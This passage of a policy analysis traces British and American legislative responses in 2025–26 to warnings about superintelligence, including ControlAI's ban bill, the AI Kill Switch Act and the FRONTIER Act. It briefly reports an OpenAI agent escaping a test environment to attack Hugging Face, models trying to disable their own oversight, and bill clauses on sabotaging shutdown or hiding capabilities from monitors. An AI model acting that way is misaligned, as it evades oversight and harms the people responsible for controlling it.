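Kanishka Narayan, the minister, never mentioned extinction or superintelligence, and he said the government did not speculate about future legislation. He said that regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use", through existing laws on data, equality, competition and online safety. France, Germany and Italy had used a similar argument against the EU's rules on general-purpose models. In both cases, the argument did not address the concerns of people such as Lake, who feared the models themselves.

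### The Lords and the MI5 warning

In the autumn of 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in his annual lecture of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, led a short debate on this warning on 8 January 2026. He thanked ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech, according to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2026).

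Fairfax asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. In the words Fairfax quoted, McCallum had referred to potential risks and had not mentioned extinction. But because he was a security chief, his warning was harder for sceptics to dismiss as speculation or marketing than the 2023 warnings from scientists and executives. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, pointed out that the fears now came from "the head of MI5 no less".

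Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, and Baroness Ritchie joined Fairfax in citing the extinction warning. Goldsmith also asked about where a government could intervene. The most advanced models depend on chips that few machines in the world can make, and companies install those chips in large data centres, some in Britain. He asked who should have access to the chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those of nuclear power plants.

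Other peers doubted the premise or reinterpreted it. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought human-level AI was heavily hyped and preferred to talk about power cuts and undersea cables. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher known for her work on children's online safety, argued that AI would escape control only because people had designed systems "in which no one is responsible". She had in mind the government's dependence on American suppliers, including a £240 million defence contract with the software company Palantir. She treated loss of control as a present accountability problem that could grow into something worse, a view close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

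Harding offered a precedent for banning a technology without an emergency. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to review research on human embryos. Scientists could then keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days, but Warnock's committee recommended a limit of 14 days, which Parliament made law in 1990 and which has lasted for decades. If Parliament could treat superintelligence the same way, it might be able to pass a ban through ordinary politics, whatever Floyd's test suggests. However, a 14-day limit is easy to check, and nobody has agreed on how to tell that a model is approaching superintelligence. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative spokesman, made a related complaint when he asked for a shared definition of artificial general intelligence.

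Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted that advanced AI had become relevant to national security, but said McCallum's warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He mentioned £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable and noted that some experts expected artificial general intelligence by 2030. He personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether regulating AI only where people use it gave developers of general models "a free pass". Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He did not take up any of Fairfax's three requests.

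On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked Baroness Lloyd, another minister, about superintelligence. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Hunt quoted McCallum and then the AI Security Institute, which had warned that the worst case was "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Nobody used the words "existential" or "extinction". Hunt asked ministers to start talks with other countries on safety controls. Lloyd replied that experts disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, and that the Institute would keep watch. When Clement-Jones asked what had happened to the promised rules, she said, as Narayan had, that the government did not speculate on legislation.

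| | Commons, 10 December | Lords, 8 January | Lords, 26 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who spoke or asked questions, besides the minister | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Called AI an existential or extinction risk | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Asked for a ban on superintelligence | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mentioned harms already occurring | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Minister's position on a new AI law | No commitment | No commitment | No commitment |

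The table leaves out MPs who only interrupted someone else's speech. Present harms received less attention in the Lords than in the Commons. The difference in topic explains this more simply than crowding out does, since Fairfax and Hunt had asked about systems that might escape control, while Mohamed's motion covered AI safety in general. Peers also had other occasions to discuss present harms. Baroness Browning said on 8 January that the House debated the harms of the internet almost every week.

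Peers raised superintelligence with ministers twice more within days, bringing the total to four times in less than four weeks. On 29 January Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament. On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when superintelligence would arrive, and Leong again cited 2030, according to the same site. He added that the government would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, without stifling innovation, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026). None of these occasions involved a vote, so at most they show identification.

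### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI helped write speeches, and Ritchie credited its briefings in the January debate. Its staff had also sat in the public gallery in December. The group asked members of both Houses to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and more than 125 had done so by July 2026, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). They made up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses but came from several parties.

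The campaign wanted members to accept the danger first, which is the identification stage in Roe's account, and leave the argument about regulation for later. Its wording also joined two referent objects, humanity and Britain's position in AI. Berger, who led the effort in the Lords, told Ahmed that leading companies were racing towards something that could be "an existential threat to humanity". She also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development and relied completely on American and Chinese models. For her, success would mean the government formally recognising the threat, putting guardrails in place and investing heavily in British AI, though a minister could make that investment without doing anything about the threat.

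The July break-out, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, gave the campaign an incident to cite. Ahmed reports that the agent was outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. Berger was dismayed at how far she had to scroll through the news to find the story. That month Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome, a Westminster news site, that the government must treat superintelligence as "a national security priority" and make it part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies.

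Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher briefly make the case for a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill and published it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement through the G20. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. They called for "a coalition of the willing" against a national and international security threat.

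The letter had fewer signatures than the earlier statement of concern, which suggests that some members agreed about the danger but did not support the ban. The comparison is rough, because the campaign had months to collect support for the statement but ControlAI published the letter within three days of the bill's introduction.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that backbenchers' bills seldom get enough parliamentary time to become law, so without government support this one had little chance. The Commons scheduled its second reading, the next stage, for 13 November. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to an issue, and this one prompted a public refusal from the government on a subject ministers had avoided in December.

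### What the bill would ban

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

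The definition does not mention intelligence, and the word "extinction" appears nowhere in the draft. The definition would exclude a system that surpassed every living scientist if that system posed no danger to those four authorities. It could include a much narrower system that was good only at disabling military and police networks. Section 3 also does not require the system to act on its own, so it could cover an AI weapon under complete human control. By Sartori's test, the definition does exclude some things, including most harms to individuals. But it describes a danger to the state, while campaigners mostly warn of a danger to humanity.

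Nobody can safely wait to see whether a system is able to overcome the army, so most of the draft concerns what it calls precursors:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs such as computing power. The largest suppliers would have to keep a register of customers and report suspicious use.
- **Skills** are four abilities that a system can exercise without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
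- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, AI that carries out AI research with little human direction, and bans work on it outright.

A person would commit an offence by deliberately doing work designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, or by recklessly ignoring the risk of doing either. Individuals could face life in prison. Companies could be fined 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the destruction of the models involved. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

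The word "facilitate" makes the ban much broader than it appears from section 3. It could cover a company in Leeds that trains a model to break into banks' networks, with the banks' permission, so that the banks can repair the weaknesses it finds.

1. The model cannot overcome the police or the government, so it is not a superintelligence.
2. The company set out to make the model better at gaining unauthorised access to computers by itself, which is a precursor skill.
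3. Section 7 counts work designed to bring about a material improvement in such a skill as facilitating superintelligence.
4. The company intended to protect the banks, but section 7 rules out good intentions as a defence.

Read literally, the section would make the engineers guilty of an offence that carries a life sentence. A court might read it more narrowly, and ministers could write regulations on the precautions that developers must take. But the draft has no exemption for defensive security work. The ban on accelerants could apply even more broadly because, as Mohamed told the Commons, companies are already trying to use AI to speed up AI development.

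The draft would also give the home secretary, who is responsible for policing and counter-terrorism, emergency powers over AI companies. The home secretary, rather than the minister for AI, could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and could renew the order after explaining the reasons to Parliament. The plan meets Floyd's test of an exceptional measure because it creates new powers and uses the security apparatus. It goes well beyond anything California legislators voted for.

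A ban in one country cannot prevent superintelligence. The offences would cover only work done at least in substantial part in the United Kingdom, or work that someone directed or caused to take place there, so an American company could continue training a model in Texas. The draft therefore required the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and to convene a meeting of ministers at least once every half-year.

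### The human rights committee's report

On 14 September, three days after the letter to Burnham, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published the results of an inquiry that had lasted more than a year. Sobel chaired the committee by then, but Lord Alton, a crossbench peer, had chaired hearings in 2025 and the meeting that agreed the text on 9 September, the day after Sobel introduced his bill.

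The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its summary describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that fall hardest on Black and minority ethnic people, programs that flag workers for discipline without good reason, facial recognition in public places, and sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. It does not mention extinction. The committee found that British law mostly applies when someone deploys an AI system, which allows large developers to pass liability on to less powerful customers. It recommended a dedicated AI bill, with these main parts according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026):

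- duties that increase with the level of risk and apply to everyone in the supply chain, including developers;
- a ban on uses that are incompatible with human rights, such as subliminal techniques, with a public consultation on the details;
- official approval before anyone can supply or deploy a high-risk system;
- a duty to tell people when AI may significantly affect them, and stronger safeguards for automated decisions;
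- a single independent regulator with power to set codes of practice and punish violations.

The committee's report includes superintelligence among the things it would ban. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the committee as saying that the prohibitions would cover very powerful systems, "such as Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence", that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. The committee cites "the very serious human rights risks" as its reason. It endorsed something close to Sobel's ban, but placed it at the top of a scale that starts with software for planning social events. It treated people's rights as what was under threat and proposed ordinary regulation as the remedy. The committee's announcement of the report mentions the ban on subliminal techniques but not the ban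 on superintelligence.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about existential risk during its AI inquiry, but the report it then wrote was mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress. Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, says he quoted Hinton's and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings about existential threats as context for the inquiry, which later heard from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025) records that in December the committee questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI may be uncontrollable, and Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work. Alton asked them about doomsday scenarios.

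### Whether the ban crowded out the wider law

Sobel's two projects count against one version of the crowding-out argument, that politicians who take up extinction risk lose interest in present harms. He promoted a ban on superintelligence and a law on biased or intrusive AI within a week of each other, and his committee put both into one proposal. Others were pressing for the wider law at the same time, including Lord Holmes, who in June had called in the Lords for an AI bill covering every sector, for the sake of citizens, consumers and creative workers, according to Parallel Parliament.

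The government acted on neither project. It rejected the ban within days and let the two-month deadline for answering the committee pass without making any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Ministers seem to have had a reason for inaction that predated the campaign. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The narrow measures on present harms fared better. In December 2025 Narayan described a new offence covering AI models adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse, which could be justified without mentioning superintelligence.

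One piece of evidence does support the critics. In October 2025 a witness told the human rights committee that the bill Labour had promised would deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's", and would be too narrow to manage systems such as ChatGPT, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Labour had promised frontier rules but not a general AI law, which may have made a general law seem less urgent. But the government never introduced the frontier bill either, so the promise probably didn't take parliamentary time away from a general law.

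A Canadian committee directly debated whether extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harms. On 26 January 2026, the same day as Hunt's question, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada told the House of Commons ethics committee that smarter-than-human AI was the biggest threat to Canadians' safety. He asked the government to pivot as it had for Covid-19 and "reassess the priority of other files", which is the shift that critics of extinction warnings fear. He conceded that chatbots linked to suicides, scams and lost jobs did not in themselves justify action across the whole of government, but said they mattered because of where they were heading. Mr Barrett, the first MP to question him, answered that "we might first have to address these very real and serious challenges". Another member, Mr Thériault, asked whether defending against ever more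 powerful systems was a losing strategy and somebody would eventually have to stop their development (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2026). The AI researcher Connor Leahy told the same committee that acknowledging the risk was a first step towards "stigmatizing and potentially outlawing" superintelligence (openparliament.ca). ControlAI was following the same sequence in Britain, starting with acknowledgement of the risk.

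### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, now minister for AI, the right to attend Cabinet. In November a third group of legislators, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, added to the pressure on the government. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British law on frontier AI. For example, the AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine a model before release, companies have no general duty to report incidents, and ministers have no power to halt a deployment. The committee recommended filling all ten gaps. It also recommended a duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

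It argued mainly that businesses and the public will not adopt AI they distrust, and it pointed to AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. This argument for strong frontier-risk measures does not depend on extinction, though people worried about extinction had predicted this sort of failure. It also suited a government that wanted growth better than Sobel's argument did, and the chair, Liam Byrne, is a Labour MP.

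On 30 November Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This was a much graver warning than ministers had given in January, when Lloyd described superintelligence as a matter of debate. Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

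*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he put the international principles ahead of a British AI bill. In effect, he adopted a mild version of the international part of ControlAI's draft and left out the offences, inspections and emergency powers. In the terms Roe applied to Iraq, he had identified the threat himself but was not yet asking Parliament to mobilize against it.

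A good argument for this order is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models beyond the reach of British law, as the business committee noted, so domestic rules could do little about a model that escapes from a laboratory in California. But the EU has the same problem and still imposes duties on any company that sells models in its market, and the committee wanted domestic laws and a convention together. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, whose agreement Sears thought essential, but any text that both would sign in 2027 may be weak. Britain had found the Paris declaration of 2025 too weak to sign.

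Burnham's choice may turn out to be the strongest British evidence for crowding out. The human rights committee wanted a bill that would protect people from biased and secretive decisions as well as from uncontrollable models. Protection from such decisions does not need a treaty, and if it waits for the Compact, concern about human control will have helped to delay it. However, the government had already gone more than two years without an AI bill, and for most of that time its ministers talked about growth and said very little about losing control.

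## The US Congress and the White House in 2026

Burnham's Manchester Compact would need US support. Existential language returned in the United States in the summer of 2026, about a year after most officials had dropped it. Members of Congress responded with proposals ranging from yearly audits to a permanent ban on superintelligence. President Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax and two weeks later signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

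### Why the language returned

The Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives on shutting down dangerous AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, cites both incidents as proof that the danger "is no longer theoretical". Blumenthal had relied on a hypothetical example in 2023, when he asked his colleagues to imagine a machine contaminating Washington's water.

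People in the industry were also issuing warnings again. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that by September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were at odds with Trump over their calls for more government oversight. Some employees went further than their bosses. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". He and a safety researcher at OpenAI endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence, which would halt much of their employers' work. The 2023 statement on extinction, by contrast, had not committed its signatories to any measure, and OpenAI later opposed SB 1047.

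The warnings and the incidents came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. A member who sponsored a bill in July may have been reacting to a hack, which Congress would take seriously even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### A ban on superintelligence and a declared emergency

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made the most drastic proposal. They announced it around the time Sobel introduced his bill in the British Parliament, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered the two bills together. They released the text on 23 September.

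Sanders and Casar's bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would count as superintelligence if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes undermining the US government. Companies would also have to pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, they would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

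The word "match" makes the ban much broader than its title suggests, because the ban also covers AI that equals people. The strongest models of 2026 already equal people at many kinds of intellectual work, and a court might find that the ban covers some of them. Cappelletti describes the threshold as exceeding human ability, so news readers may think the bill is narrower than it is.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Some existing models may have these characteristics. In Lieu's press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that advanced models had tried to disable their own oversight during controlled tests.

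The bill meets Floyd's test for an exceptional measure, because few people would accept a pause on an entire industry's main research without a grave threat. It also follows the pattern that worried Sears, in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of a shared danger. Casar said some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

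By early December Sanders had also declared a national emergency over AI and asked both chambers for "immediate and bold action", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). His declaration has no legal force, because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the power to declare a national emergency to the president. It is still the most complete securitizing move by an American legislator, since Sanders named a threat, called it an emergency and asked for two exceptional measures, a pause and a ban. Neither chamber adopted either measure.

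Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also supported a pause. She proposed a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in the same 1946 law that restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran asked for less in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), whose long title refers only to "shutting down certain technology" and names no danger. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

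They would also have 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Tom's Hardware lists four kinds:

- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful order to shut down;
- concealment of a capability from the people monitoring the model;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

The department could then order the company to slow the system down or switch it off. The casualty threshold is a fifth of California's and the damage threshold is a tenth, and the last three kinds of incident require no casualties. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. If that summary is complete, the phrase fails Sartori's test, because many ordinary software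 faults are unintended and risky. Most of the limits on the bill's scope come from its cost and revenue thresholds.

The bill might not have covered the breakout that its sponsors cited. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A reportable incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside an internal test of hacking ability. One could argue that the test ended when the agent got out, but the model would still have been unreleased. The sponsors introduced the bill only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so perhaps they had already written most of it. The gap for unreleased models also weakens the EU's case against OpenAI, because US and EU legislators both assumed that the danger begins when a company puts a model on the market.

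The bill's supporters gave very different reasons for it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers would trust AI they could switch off. Chaudhry cited American leadership and national security. Of the five supporters quoted in the press release, only Connor Leahy of ControlAI mentioned human extinction, and he said that addressing it would take more than this bill. Moran, the Republican sponsor, said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". The legitimation hypothesis predicts this kind of Republican help in writing a new federal power over companies, but Moran justified the power as stewardship of a useful technology.

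### The FRONTIER Act and the argument over state laws

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a more detailed bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, so his sponsorship is a larger change than Moran's. They published a draft in June as the Great American AI Act and introduced its core in July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

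The bill would place different duties on three tiers of developer, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
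| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Let a licensed outside verifier assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Legislators removed the same yearly audit requirement from the bills in California and New York. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and a company could challenge either in court.

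The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk with small changes. One adds non-public help with a cyber weapon to the list of behaviours. In the earlier hospital example, California's definition would not cover the attack if a human hacker directed the model at every step, but the federal one might. The federal bill also counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if it hurts no one. That clause has no exception for tests, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the July break-out, though the bill's definitions do not include "loss of control".

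Under the bill, the largest developers' safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion disaster in a given year, a verifier who multiplies the two numbers gets an expected loss of $100 million, and the model passes if it is worth more than that to society. This is riskification, since a legislator who thought survival was at stake would not normally trade it against profits and medical advances. But the definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum toll and no maximum, so it also covers extinction. A verifier who valued humanity's future as longtermists do would have to reject every model with the slightest chance of ending it. The bill lets verifiers and the officials who license them choose the method.

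The emergency power would also limit the government, because the bill makes it the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would replace improvised measures, such as the Commerce Department's use of an export law against Anthropic, with a procedure that has deadlines and judges. It would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which gives a similar power to a different department. Trahan's office dated its summary 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the break-out, so that incident is very unlikely to have inspired the emergency power. But Trahan used the incidents to press for a vote, saying that Congress had to act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases.

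The most serious opposition came from other safety advocates, who objected to the bill's effect on state laws. The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but argued that the states had done far more for children (Roll Call, 2026). LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, advised Congress to reject the draft but thought a version with narrower effects on the states and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

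A frontier-risk bill could crowd out protections against present harms by overriding the state laws that contain them, even if Congress had time for both. Critics of extinction warnings had mostly overlooked this route. The sponsors responded to the objection in their July bill, which explicitly preserved laws protecting minors, rules on how people use AI, and laws of general application. The main laws still at risk were other frontier-risk measures, since the summary named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law as targets. The sponsors' June draft would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

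On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would make the federal rules a floor, overriding only weaker state laws. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents if the federal deadline were longer, and developers in California would face audits that the state legislature had dropped. Trahan had not published bill text by the end of the month. Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, also with a federal floor.

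Companies that want a single rulebook would gain little from a federal floor, because states could still add new duties every year. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

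### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump answered the warnings on 14 September by calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

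Trump denied the danger, which made it unnecessary to argue about frontier-risk measures. Most earlier opponents of such measures, including Newsom, had not denied it. Republican Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina disputed the word "hoax", though he too wanted the industry to write the first rules.

Johnson's reply gives some support to Kayser-Bril's theory that warnings of extinction help companies keep control of their own regulation, since he heard the warnings and told the companies to regulate themselves. But several of the companies were asking for something other than self-regulation. Amodei called for "strong regulation" in democracies and said he would accept a pause if it was verifiable and included China. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican House member from Kentucky, made the critics' case against Amodei, saying that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate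 them.

Trump softened his tone in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He had gone from denying the problem to accepting that someone should manage it, but he still did not want Congress to legislate.

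### "Super Intelligence" as a stretched concept

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". He had said the week before that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The table shows how differently people used the term and its close variants.

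| System | Superintelligence in the usual sense | "Super Intelligence" under the order | Banned under the Sanders and Casar summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter on an agency's mail server | No | Yes | No |
| The strongest models on sale in 2026 | No | Yes | Arguable |
| A system that equals people at a broad range of tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| A system far beyond people at every intellectual task | Yes | Yes | Yes |

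The order drops the main property of superintelligence, that it surpasses people, and keeps an exact legal definition of AI. This would be only a change of name if everyone adopted the new usage, but it is concept stretching in Sartori's sense because researchers, legislators and campaigners still use the older one. The same word now refers both to what Sanders wants to outlaw and to the whole industry that Trump promotes. A reader who sees "Super Intelligence" in a federal document cannot tell whether the term covers AI as simple as a spam filter.

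Courts should have little trouble, since the legal definition has not changed and the Sanders and Casar bill defines its own term. Confusion is likelier in speeches and opinion polls, where a proposal to ban superintelligence may sound like a proposal to ban all AI. Trump had already described superintelligence as something to win, telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An agency that wants to warn about systems beyond human control will need another name for them. Trump's stated reason was about image, and there is no evidence that he meant to weaken the proposed ban.

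Sanders and Casar also stretched the word by applying it to systems that only match human abilities. Their definition still has a test for what it excludes, although that test is hard to apply.

### The White House Accord

On the day of the naming order, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that continued the policy of a 2 June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. That order gave the government access to some models for 30 days before release, instead of the 90 in earlier drafts, and expressly rejected compulsory licences, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported that month.

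The task force added deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Under the accord, companies voluntarily commit to a version of what the FRONTIER Act would require. The accord could take effect a year sooner, because the bill gives large developers at least a year to arrange their first audit. Under the bill, an auditor could have no financial stake in the company, the company would have to publish the results with redactions, and the government could fine it up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company that breaks its commitments under the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger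 instead.

Congress took no part in the accord, so it gave no formal support in Roe's sense. Biden's reporting duty also rested on presidential authority, and it ended when the president changed. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", not inside the security apparatus, but Trump gave the job to the head of the intelligence agencies. Under Floyd's test, using that apparatus for a new problem is a sign of securitization, though the measures were voluntary and Trump had just called the threat to humanity a hoax.

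### What Congress had enacted by early December

Congress had enacted no frontier-risk statute. The main proposals stood as follows, with the penalties as Broadband Breakfast and Trahan's office describe them.

| Proposal | Strongest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar ban | 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" for companies | Unveiled in September, with little chance in a Republican Congress |
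| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | $10 million per violation per day; criminal penalties for wilful violations of emergency orders | Introduced in July; revised outline in November without a bill text |
| White House Accord | None in law | First deadline on 31 December |

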